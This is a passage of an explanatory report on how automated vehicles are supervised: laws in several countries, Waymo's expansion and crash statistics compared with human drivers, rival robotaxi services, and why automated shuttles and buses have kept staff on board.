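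Most of this is not yet in force. The government aimed for 2026 but now expects the full system in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would bring the passenger permits forward so that small pilots without a safety driver could begin from spring 2026. Other trials follow existing law and a government code of practice, which call for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. A remote operator has to watch as closely as a safety driver would.

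### United States: federal rules for the vehicle, state rules for the driving

Federal law has almost no rules on who must supervise an automated vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance without prior approval. The standards do not require a person at the wheel, so a car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet every standard while driving with nobody inside.

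Some standards assume that a vehicle has manual controls. The brake standard, for example, refers to a pedal. A manufacturer that leaves these controls out needs an exemption, even though removing an unused steering wheel does not change how the automated system drives. This put purpose-built shuttles at a disadvantage compared with robotaxis based on ordinary cars. Shuttles entered the country under temporary import permits with conditions.

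Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It declared in 2022 that the vehicle met the standards, and NHTSA investigated that claim. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, the first for an American-built vehicle under a programme that had previously covered only imports. A commercial service needs a different exemption, known as Part 555, for which Zoox also applied. It covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and normally lasts two years. These limits don't concern supervision and apply regardless of the skill of the people watching the vehicles.

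There is no federal standard for remote assistance either. Senator Markey (2026) accepted, when he asked NHTSA to investigate, that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance such as AVSC's recommendations. A federal rule could usefully start with what the vehicle must do when no remote operator responds. A minimum number of staff would be harder to justify, since more capable vehicles need fewer.

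States decide who may drive, and their rules differ. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. For driverless tests, California requires a two-way link between the vehicle, its passengers and a remote operator. The company must continuously monitor this link and the vehicle's status, but it doesn't have to follow every movement in traffic. In April 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed more detailed rules on the qualifications and training of remote staff.

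California police had nobody to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic rule. Since July 2026, a state law has let them send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law and required no human on board. In 2025, it added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

New York has allowed tests only with a person at the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. A driverless car with the same remote staff can therefore legally carry passengers in one state but not in another.

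### Bills that would require a human on board

Some American legislators want to require a person on board even after testing ends. In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human safety operator in every automated vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, whether it was testing, hauling goods or carrying passengers. The bill would have covered full-size buses but not ordinary robotaxis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters union has backed bills that would require a human safety operator in automated vehicles more generally.

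The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, argue that a heavy vehicle can kill many people if its software fails, and that a trained person can intervene and deal with emergencies. They also say they want to protect jobs. The companies reply that human error contributes to most crashes and that regulators should judge each system on its safety record. They also argue that a permanent requirement would amount to a ban because it would remove the financial reason for automation.

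The union's safety argument is strongest for new systems and for problems after a stop. A person on board can help an injured passenger or move a broken-down vehicle long before a technician arrives. The argument is weaker for the last second before a crash, as the Tempe crash showed. A law that permanently requires somebody on board makes no exception for a system that has become safer than its safety drivers.

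The companies' argument is also incomplete, because the fact that people cause most crashes doesn't show that a particular automated bus causes fewer, and regulators have hardly any safety record to judge. A supervision requirement that ends once a vehicle meets a published standard would address most of both sides' safety concerns. It wouldn't protect jobs, and legislators who want to do that should say so and compare it with other ways of helping drivers.

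### Japan and China

Japan has permitted Level 4 services since April 2023, when an amended Road Traffic Act came into force. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which asks the local mayor's opinion. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works at a remote monitoring station with pictures and sound. A remote supervisor must make sure the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated operation if it fails. After an accident, the operator must send someone to the scene. The supervisor is not a driver and doesn't need to be ready to steer.

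China has no comprehensive national law on driverless vehicles, but its transport ministry issued safety guidelines in December 2023. Under these guidelines, an automated city bus must have a driver or safety officer on board, and trucks should generally have one too. A fully automated taxi operating in a designated area may use a remote safety officer instead, if the city consents and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles.

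This is one of the few official ratios anywhere, and it is far stricter than Waymo's ratio of one agent for about 43 vehicles. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't reward a company whose vehicles seldom need help. Because buses have separate rules, two vehicles with the same software may also need different staffing.

Cities have filled some of the gaps in national law. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle pay for damage when the vehicle is at fault. The owner or manager can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

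### European and UN rules on the vehicle

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve Level 4 driving systems, and a manufacturer that wants to sell the same bus in several European countries depends mainly on it. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or between fixed points, as well as automated parking. It defines a "remote intervention operator" as someone who may stop the vehicle, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes or support its passengers, but may not drive it. The manufacturer's safety concept determines whether a vehicle needs such an operator.

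The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is safe within its domain, but it does not determine who may run a service on a particular street. Germany still requires its own approval for the operating area.

The EU also limits these approvals to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. In 2022 the European Commission said it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but the cap still applied in late May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The cap is high enough for most bus operators, but it may be too low for a manufacturer to recover the cost of developing the system.

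A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would apply more widely. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. It would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, submit to tests and report on the vehicle's performance in service. National traffic law would still determine who has to supervise the vehicle.

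A UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the countries that apply such regulations, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. So even a vote in June could not have brought the regulation into force by early December 2026. The UN drafted a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China, which do not use its system of mutual approvals and would have to turn the text into national rules themselves.

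### Does the EU AI Act's oversight rule apply to vehicles?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which looks like the obvious rule for this subject, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These people should be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the risk and the context. The article doesn't require anyone to be on board or to watch all the time.

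Article 14 hardly applies to vehicles, however. Article 2(2) exempts products under certain older laws from nearly all of the act's requirements, and those laws include the EU's type-approval rules for motor vehicles and its directive on mainline railways. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages write that the act classifies autonomous driving systems as high-risk and therefore gives manufacturers strict documentation duties. Because of the exemption, the claim about documentation duties is misleading.

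The act affects vehicles indirectly, through Articles 107 and 109, which require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A future version of Regulation 2022/1426 might therefore include more on how a remote operator's screen should counter overconfidence. Until then, building a bus that is hard to supervise does not breach Article 14.

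The act may apply differently to control-room software because it isn't part of the approved vehicle. The act separately lists safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk. It is debatable whether that category includes a program that ranks requests from a fleet of robotaxis.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act to delay its high-risk rules and give companies more time. The rules would start to apply by December 2027 for listed uses such as traffic management, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to vehicles because Article 14 would still not cover them.

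### The requirements compared

| Jurisdiction | Person on board required? | Remote person required? | Continuous watching required? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, regular Level 4 operation | No | Yes, a technical supervisor | No | Keeper and insurer, regardless of fault; supervisor if negligent; manufacturer for defects |
| Germany, test permit | In practice, yes | No | Yes | Keeper and insurer; others if negligent |
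| Germany, remote driving trial | No | Yes, a remote driver | Yes | Keeper and insurer; remote driver if at fault |
| Norway, trial permit | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | The vehicle's insurer; the permit holder must prevent harm |
| UK, trials under existing law | No, if a remote operator can take control | Only if nobody on board can take control | Yes | Driver or operator if at fault, through the insurer |
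| UK, Automated Vehicles Act, no user-in-charge | No | Yes, through a licensed operator | No | Insurer first, which may claim from the manufacturer |
| US, federal law | No | No | No | Left mainly to state law |
| California, driverless testing | No | Yes | Only of the vehicle's status and the link | Usually the company, for negligence or defects |
| Texas | No | No | No | Usually the company; the system's owner answers for traffic offences |
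| Japan, Level 4 permit | No, if the supervisor is remote | Yes, unless the supervisor is on board | Of the monitoring equipment, not every movement | Usually the operator of the service |
| China, city buses | Yes | No | Yes, by the person on board | Depends on local rules |
| China, fully automated taxis | No, with the city's consent | Yes, at least one for three vehicles | Depends on local rules | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager first |

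## How did robotaxis come to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel?

Several American states let companies decide when they are ready to remove the safety drivers from their cars. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now repeats the same steps in each new city within months.

### The steps

Waymo's employees first drive around a city to map its streets. The cars then drive themselves with a safety driver, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, at the wheel. Next the driver's seat stays empty, but only Waymo's staff may ride. Waymo then invites people from a waiting list, and later opens the service to anyone with the app. Freeway trips, where Waymo offers them, usually come last.

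Waymo went through most of this process in Dallas in about nine months. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced in November 2025 that cars there would start driving without a specialist within weeks. The company invited the first riders in February 2026, and nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list had joined by 4 August, when it opened the service to everyone (Waymo, 2026). It moved faster in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In early July 2026 Waymo was about to begin rides there with nobody in the driver's seat, for employees only, and by September anyone could hail a car, Electrek reported. Progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, which quotes Bloomberg.

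Removing the driver was hardest to justify in the first city, because the only direct evidence of how a car performs without a driver comes from driving it without one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix in 2020 at 74,000 miles. Human drivers there had 4.4 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2021, so an average driver would have had about a third of one crash over that distance, and a clean record would have proved almost nothing. Waymo had to rely on simulation, tests and its cars' record with specialists on board. It passed a million driverless miles by early 2023, with two collisions of the kind people report to the police, according to Waymo (2023).

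Waymo repeats some earlier steps when it introduces a new vehicle. When it began driving Hyundai's Ioniq 5 autonomously in July 2026, it put specialists at the wheel, although thousands of its other cars were already running without them.

By October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. The service covered 15 metropolitan areas in November.

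Waymo (2025) counted over 14 million trips in 2025 and aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target. According to El Comercio's *California prohíbe los robotaxis de Waymo en sus autopistas* (2026), the company reported 500,000 trips a week in May and more than half a million in November.

### A wider area, freeways and floods

Once a service is open, Waymo expands the area it covers. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let it drive in the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A different regulator gave it permission to carry passengers across 18 counties only in August 2026. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so the area where it may operate is much larger than the area where people can get a ride.

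Freeway service has gone less smoothly. Freeways have no pedestrians or cross traffic, but cars travel fast, and a work zone can close a lane that was open an hour earlier. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to update their software and resumed the rides on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

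Despite the repair, three Waymos entered an active work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

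CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The same car may therefore need a safety driver on Interstate 280 but not on the street beneath it. Waymo removed the driver from one operating domain at a time, and it could bring the driver back the same way.

Driving in bad weather is the least finished step. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove in. That day Waymo narrowed the approved operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles to exclude more conditions in which they might meet deep water at speed. A month later Waymo still had no final remedy when floods in Atlanta caught several cars and it paused the service there, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes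 after safety and software concerns*. Snow has hardly been a factor yet, because the cities in Waymo's safety statistics get very little of it, but Denver will be a real test this winter.

### How Waymo's crashes compare with those of human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the five areas the company uses for its statistics. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company would expect from human drivers. They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles, 95% fewer than the expected 0.21. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than the company would expect from human drivers.

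The reductions differ a good deal by type of crash. The counts below are for crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
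| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. That makes sense if most of them are other drivers running into a Waymo, which careful driving can only partly prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

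The expected figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

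Chance has little effect on the totals. About 182 injury crashes happened where human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. Serious crashes are rarer, with about 3 where 58 would be expected, so the interval is wider, from 85% to 99%. Both intervals treat the human crash rate as exact. The numbers for a single city can be too small to support a conclusion. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but an average human driver would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

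### What outsiders make of the figures

Teoh and colleagues repeated the comparison with another method. They read accounts of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its cars very rarely rear-ended other cars, but the evidence that other drivers rear-ended them less often is borderline.

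Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to draw a conclusion.

Waymo's apparent safety advantage depends more on the choice of human benchmark than the headline percentages suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest districts, whereas the lower IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and counts only crashes recorded by police. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the IIHS figure, even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes every alleged injury. The advantage is therefore uncertain in size but probably real.

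Empty cars account for part of the gap between Waymo's injury crash rate and the expected human rate. Nobody was in 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed, and most of those crashes damaged only property. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, roughly a third of the expected human rate. Taxi drivers also drive without fares, so this correction goes too far.

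A better objection is that robotaxis should not be compared with the average driver. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, while a robotaxi mostly replaces a sober working driver. According to Gothamist, a report from Sam Schwartz's transport research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars.

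This is the right comparison to attempt, but there is little evidence for that number. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, writes that one crash makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the data are consistent with anything from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate. The researchers also noted discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxis across a wide range of outcomes, which is a good reason for cities to start collecting that data.

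Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference in injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where the DMV lost patience. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that nobody has enough data on deaths yet, and Waymo agrees that its mileage is too small to test the difference. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash counts also exclude incidents in which the car touches nothing, such as when one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during San Francisco's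 power cut.

### The crash reports from Los Angeles

In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* reviewed the reports Waymo had filed for Los Angeles County, which covered 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. Just over 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, 15% caused a possible injury, and less than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186.

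Crash counts rose because there were more cars. Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to under 6 in 2026. Part of that drop probably comes from a federal change in June 2025 that let companies stop reporting very minor contacts. But California's passenger-service regulator still counts any contact, and its count also fell, from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, while mileage grew by 18%.

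The newspaper also lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo that did not appear to be at fault. On 19 January 2025 a human-driven Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. The crash killed a person in one of the cars, which was pushed into an empty Waymo. This was the first fatal crash to involve an automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel, and the one Miller singles out in the New York figures. In Arizona in 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, fell into the road and died. In August 2026 a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a crash in Dallas that killed a pedestrian.

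If these crashes are left out because another driver caused them, crashes in which human drivers were hit while waiting at a light should be left out too. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault for both its vehicles and human drivers. Fault does matter when judging whether a safety driver would have helped. A safety driver in a queue at a red light could not have prevented a crash with a car arriving at 98 mph.

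### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is a warning against assuming that they match Waymo. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month and never recovered.

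Tesla and Zoox have each relaxed one condition but kept another strict. Understanding Robots, a newsletter whose author rode with all three American companies in San Francisco, described their services in early October 2026.

| Service | At the wheel | Where it goes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Nobody | Anywhere in its service areas | About 4,000 cars |
| Tesla, Texas | Nobody in at least part of the fleet | General taxi service | At least 158 driverless cars |
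| Tesla, California | A safety driver | Much of the Bay Area, from San Jose to Berkeley | Not published |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | Nobody; the car has no wheel | A fixed list of places such as hotels and the airport | About 100 cars in all its cities |
| Zoox, San Francisco | Nobody; the car has no wheel | For most people, from one storefront to about a dozen destinations, free of charge | Part of the same 100 |

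In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with nobody else on board, in only a handful of cars. The rest of the fleet had a monitor in the passenger seat, who could not easily steer. By April, about 25 cars were driverless. Tesla then registered its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and had 158 of them in Texas by early October. It also had hundreds of Model Ys there, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many still carried a monitor.

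A day after the Cybercab's launch in Austin, the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into whether Tesla had properly certified it. Tesla stopped its Austin service at 11 pm because, Elon Musk said, the cars might run over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Tesla's vehicles don't use lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo and Zoox rely on, and there are no good data on how safe Tesla's vehicles are without a driver.

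In California, regulators have so far required a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, so a smooth ride across the Bay Area is weak evidence of how well the car drives itself. A smooth ride in a Zoox is also weak evidence, because Zoox may have picked streets that suit its cars. Its cars have no steering wheel, and therefore no place for an ordinary safety driver, so the obvious way to limit the risk is to limit the routes. Zoox now charges for rides in Las Vegas, after the federal agency granted its application for a commercial exemption.

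In China, Baidu's Apollo Go began paid rides with no company staff on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, at first only in the daytime. In Beijing, Baidu and Pony.ai moved the safety officer from the driver's seat to the passenger seat before removing the officer, much as Tesla later did in Austin. The analyst Lei Xing told The New Republic in 2026 that Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai together had about 3,000 vehicles. Under the national guideline of one remote officer for every three vehicles, removing the driver saves these companies much less labour than it saves Waymo.

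### What helps a robotaxi do without a driver

Robotaxi passengers sit, and Waymo requires them to wear seat belts, so the car can brake harder than a bus with standing passengers. Everybody was belted in 28 of the 33 occupied Waymos in the IIHS sample.

A robotaxi also carries one party at a time, usually people who know each other, so nobody has to settle quarrels between strangers or check that everyone is out in an evacuation. In some cities, Waymo lets teenagers from 13 ride alone on a parent's account, with specially trained support staff they can call. Because the car can drive with nobody inside, a company can test it without a driver on real streets before putting a passenger at risk.

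The free choice of route may matter most, because a company that can refuse any road, hour or stopping place needs a system that is good enough only for the rest. When Waymo stopped using freeways in May, its cars took other streets and the service continued, though its weekly trips in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June. After the April flood, it could rule out more roads in the rain. It can also pick people up round the corner if the kerb outside their door is a bad place to stop.

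Large fleets speed up learning. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a mistake by one car can lead to an update for thousands, and the company can use what it learned in Phoenix when it enters Tampa. But the cars also share faults, so a defect can affect thousands of them at once, unlike one human driver's carelessness. Regulators estimated that 100% of the 3,791 recalled cars had the flooding defect.

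All this costs a great deal before it earns anything. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors early in 2026 and later arranged $5 billion in debt. Ford and General Motors gave up their self-driving ventures after heavy losses, and Uber stopped developing its own robotaxi in 2020. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could afford to pay specialists to sit in cars for more than a decade, and can still afford to run a fleet in California that drives almost half its miles with nobody in the car.

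## Why have shuttles and buses kept staff on board longer than robotaxis?

Automated shuttles carried passengers on public roads years before Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, and they drove much more slowly. Yet nearly all of them still had a member of staff on board long afterwards. Most shuttles needed someone ready to take over the driving because their software could not manage the route alone, and the projects that ran them were too small and too short to improve it much. Bus passengers also stand and need looking after, which is the usual explanation for keeping staff on board, but it doesn't explain why those staff had to be ready to drive.

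### What braking does to people who are standing

A vehicle's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. From 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a vehicle stops in about 10 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²), and in about 41 metres at 1.5 m/s². A belted car passenger can tolerate the harder stop, but many standing passengers would struggle to keep their balance even in the gentler one.

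Krašna, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport*, tested the balance of 24 healthy volunteers with an average age of 34. The volunteers stood on a moving platform in a safety harness, with nothing to hold. In the gentlest test, the braking built up to 1 m/s² over more than four seconds. To keep their balance, 57% of the volunteers had to step when standing as if facing the back of the bus, and 96% when standing as if facing the front. At 2.5 m/s², everybody had to step. When the platform imitated a bus pulling away at 3 m/s², between 75% and 88% fell into the harness, depending on which way they faced.

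Bus drivers normally brake at 1.2 to 3 m/s², so standing passengers already depend on handrails. In *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males*, Xu, Silvano and colleagues (2021) cite earlier researchers' recommended braking limits of 2 m/s² for passengers using handrails, 1.5 m/s² for most younger passengers and 1 m/s² for anyone standing without holding on. From 40 km/h, a bus braking at these limits would take 31, 41 and 62 metres to stop.

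The original text of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex assumes that when another vehicle cuts in, an automated vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers brakes at no more than 2.4 m/s², while other automated vehicles can brake at 6 m/s². When a car cuts in and the gap is closing at 40 km/h, a robotaxi must avoid a collision if the car is at least 13 metres (1.18 seconds) ahead, but a bus with standing passengers must do so only if the car is at least 27 metres (2.47 seconds) ahead.

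If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s² for the bus too, although people on board may fall. This seems right, because a fall inside a bus usually does less harm than being run over by one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the regulation.

Gentle braking mainly limits how fast a vehicle can safely travel. A bus that brakes at 1.5 m/s² from 20 km/h stops in the same 10 metres as a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 40 km/h. Many shuttles run at about 20 km/h or less. A person on board cannot shorten the braking distance, but may see earlier that the vehicle will have to stop.

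In 2020 and 2021, staff on an automated shuttle in Fairfax, Virginia, learned where it was likely to make an emergency stop and triggered a soft stop first. The shuttle, built by the French company EasyMile, ran between a metro station and a shopping district. Its emergency stops averaged about 3 m/s², enough to slide an unbelted passenger off a seat, compared with about 0.5 m/s² for a soft stop. Over seven months, soft stops became more frequent and emergency stops less frequent. The staff were making up for the software's poor anticipation. They could also see whether somebody was still walking to a seat, which the shuttle couldn't detect.

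In the German town of Lauenburg, researchers found a similar weakness when they measured the movements of a shuttle and an ordinary diesel bus on largely the same route. The shuttle was gentler on average, but on some stretches its hardest jolts were much stronger than the bus's. The bus was also about twice as fast.

### The fall in Columbus

The fall that most changed American shuttle services happened in Columbus, Ohio, on 20 February 2020. Smart Columbus, a city technology programme, had launched two EasyMile shuttles in the neighbourhood of Linden that month. One of them left a stop with two passengers and an operator on board, WOSU reported. It was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it stopped suddenly, and a woman slid from her seat to the floor and suffered minor injuries.

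The shuttle had detected a slight deviation in its steering, according to Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024). Its safety software stopped it whenever conditions did not match a set of rules, and even insects or another vehicle's exhaust could trigger a stop. The operator had no realistic chance to prevent the fall, because the shuttle would have stopped in about a second if it braked as hard as the one in Fairfax.

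Five days later, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. The shuttles could still run without passengers, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. EasyMile called the shuttle's abrupt stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams sometimes brake even harder, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020).

To return to passenger service, the shuttles needed seat belts, signs and a recorded warning about sudden stops. Their operators needed more training, an alternative handheld controller and performance monitoring. Smart Columbus (2020) said that adjustments to the shuttles would reduce sudden stops but "not entirely prevent" them.

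Nobody could at first explain the stop in Columbus, and the other 15 shuttles might have had the same fault. That was a reason to suspend the shuttles nationwide after one minor injury, even though passengers also fall on ordinary buses. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 injuries from such falls per million passenger-kilometres. The seat belts were probably the most useful remedy. The new duties for operators made it harder to argue that a shuttle could run without one.

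Seat belts solve most of the problem of sudden braking in a small shuttle where everyone has a seat. They are less practical on a city bus, where many people travel only a few stops and passengers have to stand at rush hour. But shuttles with seat belts kept their operators too, so standing passengers cannot be the main reason for having staff on board.

### Ramps, wheelchairs and trouble on board

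Bus drivers also do a good deal of work that isn't driving. Machines or a control room can take over some of it.

| Duty | Possible without staff on board | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Sensors and software, as on driverless metros | A trapped strap, or somebody running for the bus |
| Fares | Cards, apps and occasional inspectors | Passengers with neither a card nor a phone |
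| Information | Screens, announcements and an intercom | Deaf passengers, noise, and many calls at once |
| Ramps | A powered ramp or a raised kerb | Ice, or a parked car that keeps the bus from the kerb |
| Securing wheelchairs | A backrest to reverse against, or a powered clamp | People who cannot position or belt themselves |
| Disorder and illness | Cameras, an intercom and a team sent by road | The minutes before anybody arrives |
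| Evacuation | Doors that passengers can open, and spoken instructions | Anyone who cannot get out unaided |

In the United States, transit staff must help disabled passengers use ramps and wheelchair restraints when necessary. A company that removes the staff has to find another way to provide that help.

Automated vehicles have not yet served disabled passengers well, even with staff on board. *Adapting Autonomous Vehicle Technology for Public Transport in Norway* (2025), by Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, describes a pilot with five automated cars that could not carry wheelchairs. One wheelchair user, who could walk short distances, had to leave the chair behind and was once dropped off more than 600 metres from the right place. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024), a case study of a 13-week service for older and disabled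 people, argues that designers and researchers often overlook what these passengers need.

Disabled people's organisations want different things from automation. The National Federation of the Blind in the United States has long supported automated vehicles because they could let blind people travel alone. Groups that represent wheelchair users have pressed for vehicles their members can board and secure themselves in. Most disabled passengers could ride without an attendant in a vehicle that met both demands, but many would be worse off on an ordinary bus without its driver.

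American transport unions oppose driverless buses partly because drivers also deal with violence and medical emergencies. In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) likewise expect buses to keep skilled operators, because somebody has to support passengers and keep order. They recommend that authorities include frontline staff and their unions when analysing the hazards of automation. This is sensible, since drivers know about problems on board that engineers may never have seen.

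A person on board can also make a shuttle less safe. Martelaro and colleagues describe an accident at the Tokyo Games in which a shuttle hit a blind Paralympic athlete. The operator had overridden the automated system, assuming the athlete could see the shuttle and would not cross.

Some passengers want staff on board for reassurance. Two master's theses on Ruter's pilot found that people felt uncertain without a driver, and that women worried more than men about sharing a vehicle with strangers. An emergency button and cameras may help, but they can't physically intervene between passengers. Other users told researchers they would happily use the service all over Oslo without a safety driver.

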